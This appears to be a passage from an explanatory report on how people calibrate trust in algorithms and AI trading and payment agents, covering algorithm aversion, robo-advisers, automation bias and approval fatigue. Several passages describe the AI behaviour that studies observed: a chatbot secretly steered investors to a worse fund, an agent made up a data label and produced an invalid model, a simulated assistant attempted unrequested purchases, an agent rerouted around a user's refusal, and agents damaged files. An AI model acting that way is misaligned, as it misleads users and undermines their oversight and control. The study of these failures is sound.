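The strength of the evidence explains much of the conflict. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Each clue had a known probability of being right, which was also how confident a person should have been in the clue's answer after seeing it. The researchers used clues of 16 strengths, including weak ones that earlier experiments had mostly left out.

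People overreacted to weak clues and underreacted to strong ones, and the change came at about 64%. The researchers summarised the pattern in a formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the logarithm of the odds. Converted back into percentages, the formula gives these beliefs:

| Correct belief after the clue | Belief the formula predicts |
|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% |
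| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |

In the first row, people treat the clue as nearly twice as strong as it is. Augenblick and colleagues think people have only a vague sense of how informative a clue is, so they treat every clue as closer to moderate in strength than it is.

A correct answer from an AI is often fairly strong evidence that the AI is reliable. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, an AI that was right 90% of the time was three times as likely to give a correct answer as one that was right 30% of the time. If those were the only two possibilities and both were equally likely, one correct answer should raise a user's belief that they have the better AI from 50% to 75%, which is in the range where people underreact.

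One good month is very weak evidence that an agent has skill. Suppose a customer thinks an agent is equally likely to have no skill or to beat the market by 2% a year on average. If the gap between the agent's returns and the market's has a volatility of 7.2% a year, a skilled agent will beat the market in about 53% of months and an unskilled one in 50%. One month of beating the market should therefore raise the customer's belief that the agent is skilled from 50% to 51.5%. According to the formula, it would rise to about 52.7%.

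That error is small in absolute terms and can't by itself explain why 12 of 17 copiers chose the top earner. The ranking must have contributed. It shows the most extreme result to people who don't know how extreme the best of 80 results will be by luck alone.

In a separate part of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues confirmed that people also give too little weight to the number of clues. This probably makes customers slower to learn from payments. Three hundred clean payments are strong evidence together, but each one adds little, and a customer who doesn't keep count may trust the agent about as much after 300 as after 30.

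The students in the forecasting experiment fit this account less well. A single correct forecast is only 1.4 times as likely from an algorithm that is right 70% of the time as from a coin toss, so it is fairly weak evidence, yet students were slow to use the algorithm. But they already knew its accuracy, and the experiment recorded their choices, not their beliefs. Overconfidence or a wish to stay in charge could have held them back even if they fully believed the 70% figure.

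Researchers have tested some of the possible explanations much more than others. The strength of feedback has the best support, although the direct test used abstract clues and no AI agent. The visibility of past earnings also has direct support, since Apesteguia et al. and Freer et al. both compared people who saw past earnings with people who did not. Those earnings were other people's, so rankings of AI agents may have a somewhat different effect.

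None of these experiments varied only the amount of money at stake. Freer and colleagues changed the fee for delegating, which is different from changing the stakes. Market prices offer some indirect evidence. Augenblick and colleagues analysed more than 5 million sports bets and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Beliefs implied by these prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news was not very informative. In the last two weeks before an option expired, when news was more informative, they moved too little or about the right amount. The pattern evidently persists when real money is at stake, though prices reflect the views of active traders more than those of ordinary customers.

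Someone with a trading agent will probably trust it too little in some ways and too much in others. They may keep approving $20 payments long after a clean record has made the checks unnecessary, yet double their deposit after one good quarter. A broker could check its records for this pattern by comparing when customers turn off approvals with when they add money.

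## How trust changes after a loss or an error

A trading agent will eventually lose some of its owner's money, either because the market falls or because the agent makes a mistake. Forecasting experiments suggest that people give up on an algorithm too readily after seeing it make a mistake. The evidence from investing is more mixed, and real investors have mostly reacted mildly to a bad month.

### Watching a better forecaster miss

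*Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known evidence, from five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used details such as a real past applicant's grades, test score and work experience to predict that person's eventual percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made the same prediction from the same data. In the other two, participants predicted how each US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers.

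In the first experiment, one group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. A second group watched the model make 15, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose either their own forecasts or the model's to determine their pay for all of the next ten applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them $1.

The model was more accurate than the participants in every experiment, but it still made sizable errors. On the admissions task, it was off by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 to 29 for participants. On the airline task, it was off by about four places, compared with eight for participants.

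In four of the experiments by Dietvorst and his colleagues, people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants across all five experiments who saw both the model's forecasts and a person's, 610 saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on it. Among only those who had seen the model win, the effect remained in three of the four experiments and became too weak to rule out chance in the other.

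The drop was not always large. In the biggest experiment, 795 participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes, which were bigger than the model's, did not make participants significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

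### Better beliefs and worse choices

Dietvorst and his colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles. The model's ten forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, which means about 18% of them actually came that close.

| What participants had seen | Expected success of the model | Expected success of their own forecasts |
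|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual success* | *18%* | *14%* |

Every group overestimated both the model and themselves. People who watched the model expected much less of it than people who had seen nothing, and their trust in it was much better calibrated. But they still overestimated themselves by about 19 points, so they thought they were the better forecaster, and their reliance on the model got worse.

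A brokerage app could easily have this effect, because it lists every losing trade the agent made but not the losses the user would have had trading alone.

It is harder to explain why participants who saw both sets of forecasts still tended to choose their own, since on average they expected the model to succeed more often than they would. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human picked the human. Participants reported their expectations and confidence after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice.

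High expectations may explain part of the reaction to errors. In the largest airline experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only about six right. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, a 2025 paper on dishonesty, cites earlier research in which people often expected algorithms to be nearly perfect, then lost trust in them faster than in humans after an error, regardless of how serious it was.

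It can be reasonable to lose trust in software faster than in a person after the same mistake. Suppose a customer believes that an agent gets one order in 1,000 wrong and a human assistant one in 20, and holds each belief as firmly as if it came from 100 observed orders. Each then gets the next order wrong. By the beta-binomial rule, the customer's estimate of the agent's error rate should rise elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%, while the estimate for the assistant should rise only from 5% to 5.9%. The customer has good reason to be more shaken by the agent's mistake, but should still expect fewer errors from the agent and so has no reason to give the job to the assistant.

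Participants also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That would be a sensible reason to forgive a person, since the model was a fixed formula. But practice doesn't seem to have helped people much in the first experiment, where their average error was 26.7 percentiles in the practice round and 26.6 in the paid round.

In the second experiment, some participants earned $1 for coming within 20 percentiles instead of five. They were less likely to choose the model, because the easier target made them more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model. A rising stock market might also make an agent's owner more confident in their own picks, since almost any share makes money. A single bad trade by the agent may then be enough for them to take over.

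Some of the double standard may come from people's reluctance to think badly of themselves. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model and a stranger. Seeing the stranger's forecasts lowered their confidence in the stranger from 3.1 to 2.8 out of 5, and seeing the model's forecasts lowered their confidence in the model by a similar amount, from 3.3 to 2.9. They were still less likely to choose the model after seeing its forecasts, so this reluctance can't be the whole explanation.

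### Algorithms and fund managers

In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) had young adults tie their earnings to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. The participants cared about returns and had no strong preference about who or what produced them. After seeing errors, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the manager.

In *Robo-advice and the future of delegated investment*, Merkle (2020) reports that participants favoured the algorithm at the start and in the long run, but fewer followed it for a while after it had made investment mistakes. Merkle suggests that people see finance as well suited to algorithms because it is so quantitative. A poor return may also look less like a mistake than a forecast that misses by 23 percentiles does, because people know that sound investments sometimes lose money.

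Participants were slow to move to the better performer because they confused luck with skill. Suppose an algorithm earns an average of 1 percentage point a month more than a manager, and the gap between them has a monthly volatility of 5 points. That advantage is far bigger than anyone should expect in practice, yet the algorithm will do better in only about 58% of months. An investor who always follows last month's winner will therefore use the algorithm only 58% of the time, however many years they continue. An investor who compares total returns has an 84% chance of favouring the algorithm after two years and a 94% chance after five.

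In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) ran an artificial stock market for three weeks. Whether participants adopted a trading algorithm depended mainly on how their own results compared with those it had achieved in their place. This is the right comparison, but results over three weeks are mostly luck, so the participants who turned the algorithm down may just have been lucky.

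The possibility of a loss can discourage people from using an algorithm before any loss occurs. In *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, Bizer and Filiz (2024) found that people were less willing to use an algorithm that was demonstrably better than a human expert when the decision carried a risk of loss. They suggest promoting algorithms by their potential gains rather than as a way to avoid losses. That might increase the use of bad algorithms as much as good ones.

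It is also unclear how much information people think an algorithm has. *Investor Confidence in Robo Advice*, a registered experiment, gives participants stock advice from a human or an algorithm, then asks them to estimate how many past prices the adviser saw. The researchers expect participants to think the algorithm saw fewer prices than the human, and to be more pessimistic about their shares after taking its advice. If they are right, some apparent intolerance of algorithms comes from a mistaken belief about how much information algorithms have, which a company could correct.

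### Lenders who turned the software on and off

In *Human–Robot Interaction*, Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied 4,374 randomly chosen lenders, using bidding histories from January 2015 to June 2016 supplied by a large Chinese peer-to-peer lending company. People on its platform lend to strangers and bear the loss if a borrower defaults. In April 2015, the company introduced a free robo-adviser that estimated each loan's default risk and picked loans to suit the lender's risk tolerance. Lenders could turn it off at any time, and 63% of the sample used it at least once.

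Lenders used the robo-adviser less after a month in which more of its loans defaulted, and more after a month with fewer defaults. A doubling of defaults reduced the robo-adviser's share of a lender's bids by only about 1 percentage point. Defaults from two months earlier had no clear effect. The robo-adviser's rate of return had no clear effect either, although returns matter more to a lender's wealth than the number of defaults. A default is easier to notice than a slightly lower return.

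These lenders reacted no more strongly to the robo-adviser's defaults than to their own. When defaults doubled among the loans they had picked by hand, they moved about 1.8 points of their bids to the robo-adviser. After defaults among the robo-adviser's loans, they moved only 1 point away from it, though the difference between the two responses could be due to chance.

One month of defaults is weak evidence. Suppose a lender holds 100 loans, each with a 1% chance of defaulting in a given month. The lender would see no defaults in about 37% of months, one default in another 37%, and two or more in the remaining 26%. If each loan's risk were actually 2%, a month with exactly two defaults would be only about 1.5 times as likely. A lender who thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was 2% should raise that estimate to about 14% after such a month.

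Lenders whose use of the robo-adviser varied most from month to month earned less, whether they mostly increased or reduced their use. Ge and colleagues estimate that for an average lender, with more than 350,000 renminbi in loans, a 10% rise in this variability cost about 235 renminbi a year, less than 0.1% of the money invested. The coefficients in the paper's text don't match those in its table, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

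Ge and colleagues tested whether frequent adjusters were worse investors anyway by comparing the fifth of lenders who adjusted most with the fifth who adjusted least. They matched the two groups on characteristics such as age, experience and the kind of loans they chose. The frequent adjusters still earned less, but only 134 lenders could be matched, and only 59 under a stricter rule.

Ge and colleagues conclude that it seems better to let the algorithm do the work. Their figures support using it steadily rather than erratically, but they don't show that heavy use is better than light use. In the same analysis, lenders who gave the robo-adviser a larger share of their bids had lower returns than otherwise similar lenders. Lenders who disliked the robo-adviser after trying it may therefore have lost nothing by quitting permanently.

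Owners of trading agents have the same switch and more chances to overreact, because share prices change every few seconds, while a loan default takes at least a month to appear.

### Vanguard clients in falling markets

Greig and colleagues studied why people abandon an algorithm, using data from Vanguard's hybrid service, whose clients can talk to a human adviser when markets fall. The data cover about 55,000 clients between January 2014 and March 2018. Clients with larger balances had a dedicated adviser, assigned largely by chance. A new client booked an introductory call and got an adviser who was free at that time and had room for more clients.

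For each client, the researchers scored the adviser by the proportion of the adviser's other clients who stayed with the service, so the client's own departure couldn't lower the score. They then compared clients whose advisers scored above the median with those whose advisers scored below it.

| Market in the previous month | Clients who quit each month, low-retention advisers | Clients who quit each month, high-retention advisers |
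|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0.37% | 0.28% |
| Fell | 0.51% | 0.30% |

Clients of high-retention advisers were about 23% less likely to quit after a month in which the market rose, and about 41% less likely after a month in which it fell. Better returns can't explain this, because software ran the portfolios and the advisers had virtually no influence on what it bought.

Few clients quit in any of these conditions. Even with a low-retention adviser and a falling market, only about one in 200 left each month. The differences add up slowly, and after three years 90.6% of high-retention advisers' clients remained, compared with 86.8% of the others.

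Leaving because of a market loss is usually a mistake, since the client's own shares would probably have fallen too. Some clients may have left for good reasons, such as needing the money.

To explain the pattern, Greig and colleagues use a model in which a client stays as long as the service's expected benefit outweighs the discomfort of dealing with an algorithm. A good adviser could help in three ways:

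- by raising the client's initial estimate of the service
- by making the client surer of that estimate, so that each new return changes it less
- by reducing the discomfort

Clients of high-retention advisers barely reacted to falling markets, which suggests greater certainty. In the model, these advisers reduced clients' sensitivity to performance by about 90%.

That figure rests on the assumption that clients react to a fall because they learn from it. An adviser who persuaded clients not to look at their accounts would produce the same numbers. Greig and colleagues accept that advisers may work through salesmanship rather than information. Merkle recalls that worried clients kept calling their wealth managers during the financial crisis, and treats reassuring them as part of what a human manager provides.

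Reassurance would keep clients in a bad service as well as a good one. Vanguard's clients had low-cost, diversified portfolios, so staying probably served them well. An AI agent can also talk to its owner after a loss, and it might sound as calm and well informed as a good adviser. If it has been picking shares badly, that conversation could keep the owner invested for longer than the agent's record justifies.

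Longer-standing clients did not react significantly to a falling market. Greig and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they had already learned how good the algorithm was. They could hardly have learned this so quickly from returns alone, since the customer in the earlier example needed 14 years of returns before they counted as much as a fairly ordinary starting belief. They may instead have learned what a normal fall feels like, or the most nervous clients may already have left.

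High-retention advisers still reduced quitting by about 21% among experienced clients in ordinary months. These clients should already have lost any early pessimism about returns, so Greig and colleagues think much of the advisers' effect comes from reducing clients' discomfort with using the algorithm.

The data come from fairly calm markets and end before the falls of late 2018 and early 2020. A deeper crash might have tested both groups of advisers more severely.

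### Who takes the blame

Many investors hold on to shares that have lost money but sell funds that have done the same. Chang, Solomon and Westerfield explained in *Looking for someone to blame* (2016) that investors have to admit their own mistake to sell a losing share but can blame the manager when they leave a losing fund. Merkle cites this as one reason why people like to delegate.

Whether owners blame an AI agent for a loss may depend on how much of the strategy was theirs. Someone who told an agent to buy shares in three chip makers may keep them after a 30% fall because the idea was their own. Someone who told it to find good opportunities can blame the agent for choosing the same shares and close its account. If so, owners would be quickest to dismiss the agents they had given the most freedom. To test this, researchers would need to vary who chose the strategy.

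Dismissing agents after poor results is a bad way to find a good one. Suppose an owner replaces any agent that trails the market in a quarter, and the gap between an agent's return and the market's has the volatility used earlier, 7.2% a year. An agent with no skill has a 50% chance of trailing in any quarter, and one that beats the market by 2% a year on average has about a 44% chance. The owner would dismiss the unskilled agent within a year 94% of the time, and the skilled one 90% of the time. Each replacement would also start with no record, so the owner would know less about the new agent than about the one it replaced.

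Portfolio software can make losses easier to accept. Suppose an investor owns two shares that are each worth $70 today, one bought for $100 and the other for $50. If their prospects are the same, the purchase prices matter only for tax, but the disposition effect makes the investor more likely to sell the share bought for $50. An optimiser that uses only current holdings and price movements does not take purchase prices into account, which may partly explain why the Indian clients showed less of this bias after they began using one.

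An agent built on a language model doesn't guarantee this benefit. It may be able to see what its owner paid for each share, and if the owner tells it never to sell at a loss, it would carry out that bias more reliably than the owner could.

### Whether distrust spreads to other algorithms

A bad experience with one agent may make someone warier of all agents. Biswas and colleagues found only a modest carry-over, all of it between tasks that the same AI performed.

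Among the Chinese lenders, distrust spread to software that had not caused their losses. Ge and colleagues studied roughly 1,000 lenders who were active before the robo-adviser existed. Those who had suffered more defaults on loans they chose themselves were less likely to try it. The estimated odds of adoption in the first month were nearly 30% lower for lenders with twice as many defaults.

Poor judgement doesn't seem to explain why lenders who had already seen loans default were less likely to adopt the software. Loans that defaulted only after the launch were just as good a sign of a bad lender, but they made no difference to adoption. Ge and colleagues suggest that defaults made the whole market seem risky, including any software that invested in it.

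Once the robo-adviser was available, lenders used it more after defaults among their own picks, the opposite of the earlier effect. Perhaps lenders first take a default as a sign that lending is dangerous, and only later, when they have an alternative to compare, as a sign that they are bad at choosing loans. This explanation is a guess, because the two analyses cover different groups of lenders and different periods.

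After an agent makes an error, whether users should distrust other systems depends on what those systems share with it. If the agent misread an order because of a weakness in its language model, the user has good reason to doubt another company's agent that runs on the same model, but almost no reason to doubt a robo-adviser that rebalances by fixed rules. If the fault lay in the broker's connection to the model, a different agent at the same broker could fail in the same way, and switching models there would not help. Most users can't tell these causes apart without an explanation from the company, so they are likely to distrust other systems too much or too little.

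### When the agent is at fault

The failures in these studies mostly resemble market losses. Dietvorst's model was working properly even when it mispredicted a student's percentile, because nobody can predict a percentile exactly from an application form. Some of the robo-adviser's loans would have defaulted however well it chose, and Vanguard's portfolios fell with the market. No one in these studies saw software misread a clear instruction. The evidence that people overreact therefore comes from events that justify only a small loss of trust, and it doesn't show that someone who drops an agent after it buys the wrong share is also overreacting.

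People may distinguish a loss from an error to some extent. In the lottery experiment that TWI Kreuzlingen describes, most participants kept to their first choice about whether to delegate. After a lottery paid nothing, they were more inclined to stop using the algorithm that tried to follow their preferences, but not the one that maximised the average payout.

Participants may have seen the same zero payout as bad luck in one case and as an error in the other. Anyone who asks for the highest average payout knows that some lotteries will pay nothing. When software is supposed to predict what a person wants, a zero can look like proof that it got their preferences wrong. Users may therefore be less forgiving of an ordinary market loss from an agent advertised as learning their taste for risk than from one advertised as tracking an index.

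Recovering lost money should do little to change a customer's opinion of an agent, because it doesn't change whether the agent made a mistake. One customer's agent might pay a $250 invoice as $2,500, and the supplier might return the extra money the next day. Another customer's account might fall by $2,250 along with the market and recover within a month. Only the first agent made a mistake, but both balances return to normal, so if the first customer judges by the balance, they will be too forgiving.

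How much a mistake should lower trust also depends on how clear the instruction was. With the error rates used earlier, misreading a clear order raises the chance that an agent is poor from 10% to about 85%. Suppose instead that the customer wrote "pay the Miller invoice" when there were two Miller invoices, and that a sound agent would choose the wrong one in 20% of such cases and a poor agent in 50%. The mistake should then raise the chance only to about 22%. In that case, the better response is to write clearer instructions, and perhaps to prefer an agent that asks when it is unsure.

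The urge to blame the agent makes it harder to judge what caused a loss. An owner who wrote a vague instruction can avoid admitting it by calling the result an agent error, and an owner who suffered a market loss can usually find some trade that looks foolish in hindsight. Owners who read the order and the instruction before looking at the profit or loss are less likely to fool themselves.

Even a clear error is evidence mainly about the kind of task in which it occurred. If an agent misplaces a zero in a payment, its owner has a strong reason to stop trusting it with payment amounts, but a weaker reason to stop it from rebalancing three index funds. Abandoning the agent altogether would be the safest response, but the owner would then do all the work by hand, with an error rate they have probably never measured. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) explored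 letting people adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts, as a middle course between accepting the algorithm and rejecting it.

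## Why users fail to catch an agent's mistakes

A mistake can lower someone's trust in an agent only if they notice it. In the forecasting experiments, researchers showed participants every mistake. The owner of a payment or trading agent usually has to find mistakes alone, and people who supervise agents overlook many of them.

### How automation bias works

Suppose an agent gets one payment in 200 wrong, and its owner has to approve every payment, about five a week. At first the owner compares each amount with the invoice. But the agent makes a mistake only once every 40 weeks on average, so for months these checks find nothing. The owner starts to glance at the payee and skip the amount, then to tap "approve" while thinking about something else. When the agent finally enters $2,500 instead of $250, the request looks like all the others, and the owner approves it. This is an example of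 automation bias, because the owner relied on the agent even though the invoice in front of them would have exposed the mistake.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, describes both using a definition by Mosier and colleagues. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not detect it, and a commission error is following a wrong recommendation. Approving the $2,500 payment is a commission error. If an agent watching a portfolio never mentions that one share has grown to 40% of it, and the owner doesn't notice either, the owner has made an omission error.

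Users may miss an agent's mistakes because they become complacent or fall out of practice. Both ideas come from research on older machines. Planes with autopilots still crashed, partly because crews became complacent. Skitka and colleagues, cited in the medical article *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. In process control, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who supervise them. Theirs is a position paper that reviews others' studies, and the evidence on agents themselves is still early.

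*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured the errors people make after an incorrect warning separately from those they make when a warning is missing. Participants prescribed drugs with software meant to warn them of mistakes. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect and missing warnings together raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no warning about a real problem, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. They seem to have taken the lack of a warning to mean there was no problem. A payment app that flags suspicious transfers could likewise make its users less careful with the transfers it does not flag.

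People can also become more confident as their accuracy falls. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which more than 1,300 people solved reasoning puzzles. Some could consult a chatbot programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with people working alone, those who consulted it were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Their confidence rose even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

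According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, participants rejected 20% of the faulty answers under ordinary conditions, and 42% when they could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether they were right. The owner of a payment agent has a financial incentive to catch mistakes but seldom gets immediate feedback, because nothing on the screen shows that an approved payment was wrong.

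In another experiment, the AI was usually wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that participants answered 27% of questions correctly without the AI and 9% with it, or 16% with it if they were paid for accuracy. The researchers chose a poor model so that nobody could call following it sensible delegation, but a participant who expected an ordinary chatbot had some reason to believe it. The experiment shows how much a user can lose by assuming that a new AI is as good as the last one.

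### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

The most relevant experiment for investors is *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), from the University of Bayreuth. It recruited about 3,700 people online, 2,300 as investors and the rest as advisers or banks. Over six periods, each investor received 100 units of experimental currency per period and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3%.

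final value = (amount per period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × index growth

Index growth is the same for both funds, so only the first two terms matter. Someone investing 40 units keeps 38 × 0.91 = 34.6 in fund A and 34 × 0.97 = 33.0 in fund B. Someone investing 100 keeps 89.2 in A and 91.2 in B. Fund A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units, and fund B for anyone investing 67 or more, regardless of how the index performs or how much risk the investor likes. With real investments, it is rarely this clear that a choice was wrong.

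Most investors could get advice before choosing between two funds. Some chatted with an AI, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Others used the same chatbot but were told that it belonged to their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Another group chatted with a human who earned £2.50 if the investor picked a particular fund.

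| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Investors could see both funds' fees, so following the bad advice was a clear commission error.

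The researchers had expected people to be warier of the bank's chatbot, but its influence was statistically indistinguishable from that of the neutral chatbot. Investors knew the bank had a financial interest but not which fund would earn it the bonus, so the result doesn't show whether a more specific disclosure would protect them.

Lay advisers also influenced investors, but less than the bank's chatbot did. Correct choices were 31 points higher when a lay adviser promoted the better fund instead of the worse one, compared with 55 points for the chatbot. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors met one. Professionals were about as persuasive as the two chatbots taken together when promoting the worse fund. The chatbots did 6.4 points better when promoting the better fund, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

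Greubel and colleagues also compared people who invested 67 units or more with those who invested less. The first group tended to be more financially literate, and 87.7% of them chose the better fund without help. That fell to about 48% when a chatbot promoted the worse fund, and to 70.5% when a lay adviser did. Among those who invested less, 28.1% chose correctly without help. Good advice from the neutral chatbot raised that to more than 74%, and good advice from the bank's chatbot raised it to over 85%, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

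Greubel and colleagues suspect that many people simply picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, a rule of thumb that happens to be right for larger sums. Someone who reached the right answer this way is probably easier to talk out of it than someone who did the multiplication, so these figures don't quite show that a chatbot can talk experts out of what they know.

The stakes were also tiny. The index grew by 18% a period on average, so choosing the wrong fund cost less than 10 pence on average, however much the investor put in. Few people would do much arithmetic to save that little, and they may check more carefully when choosing a pension fund. But small differences in fees also look unimportant in real life until they have compounded for 30 years. The groups took part on different days, which slightly weakens comparisons between advisers. But the researchers assigned the promoted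 fund at random within each group, so the evidence that a chatbot can steer people in either direction is strong.

### What the conversations looked like

Investors followed the AI more than they followed humans, but not because it kept them talking longer. They most often sent a single message, and they sent about as many to humans as to the AI. Both gave clear recommendations about equally often. The AI mentioned the funds' fees in 90.8% of conversations, compared with 80.5% for humans, and wrote longer, more analytical messages. Humans more often used miscellaneous other arguments. None of these differences explained why investors followed the AI more.

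Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it who had given the advice. The AI's conversations averaged 6.22 and the humans' 4.73. When the researchers accounted for this score, the gap in success between AI and humans shrank from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. When they also accounted for features of the language, such as its emotional tone, the gap was 6.3 points.

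This suggests that the AI simply argued better, although the model that rated the conversations had also written them. A different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, which makes bias towards its own writing less likely. The experiment can't separate the effect of the argument's quality from the effect of knowing that it came from an AI.

Investors also did not seem to sense that something was wrong. They rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. If a trading agent explains its choices fluently, its owner could be almost as satisfied with a bad trade as with a good one.

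### What people approve

An agent that asks permission gives its user a chance to stop a mistake. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people use that chance. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks it had been given.

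One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse each of the agent's actions, and they spent about eight seconds on each decision. They approved 94% of the necessary actions but also 40% of the unnecessary ones. Eleven people approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for, and 12 approved $12 of travel insurance.

Tiredness is unlikely to be the main cause, since the exercise took only a couple of minutes. In a second group, an automated reviewer handled the eight actions it considered safe and asked participants about the other ten. Seven of those ten went beyond the task, yet participants approved these seven 46% of the time. Many of these extras look helpful on their own, and some people may have wanted a lounge pass, especially since they weren't paying for it. To refuse, a person has to remember what they asked for as well as judge whether the proposal is reasonable.

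Approval requests don't help users catch an action the agent omits. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six simulated tasks. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars, then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent put both trades into one step of its plan but could carry out only one action per step, so it never placed the second trade.

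Among participants who could only watch, 52% trusted the outcome. Among those who could approve or correct each action as it came up, 56% trusted the outcome, though none of them got the second trade placed. Participants who could edit the plan beforehand did a little better, with 10% to 13% getting a correct result. But when the agent's original plan for setting some alarms was already right, letting people edit it cut correct results from 95% to 75% in the groups that did not supervise the later steps.

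He et al. used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models that run trading agents now, so the error rates they found are weak evidence about current products. Users' difficulty catching mistakes is more likely to persist, because a list of completed actions looks fine unless the reader compares it with the original request and checks for what is missing.

Expertise helps users catch an agent's mistakes, but it slows them down. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 professionals using an agent to build a model of which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left. When left to itself, the agent made up a substitute for that record from the same figures it then used to make predictions, so the model's accuracy was high but meaningless. Of the 15 participants who presented a trained model, 11 submitted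 one with this flaw. Experts more often broke the task down and questioned the output. People who delegated more finished more of the work but were more likely to submit something invalid. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed.

The study is small and concerns data analysis, but investors face a very similar problem. An agent that tests a trading idea on past prices can accidentally use information from after the trade, as one of Wang's simulations did, and report an excellent return. Because this error will make the chart look better than one from a valid test, the owner has to know what to look for.

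### Evidence from coding agents

The largest records of how often users approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. They cover programmers rather than investors, and no broker has published how often customers approve their agents' trades.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad, so that figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Users refuse more often when there is more to judge, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents.

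To test vigilance directly, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers in which one ordinary request per session was replaced on screen by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approvals with its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the rates in the fall from 17% to 5% come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may already have been the fastest clickers.

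Trading agents may ask for approval much less often. An owner who approves one trade a week would take a year to reach 50 requests, and their attention might recover between requests. An agent that proposes three trades every morning would reach 50 in under four weeks. No study has measured whether vigilance falls with the number of requests, their frequency, or both.

Interviews and damage reports suggest some reasons why people stop reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people can repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure without trusting the agent more. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent tried another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit they had tried to set. After that, a user may see little point in refusing.

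*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

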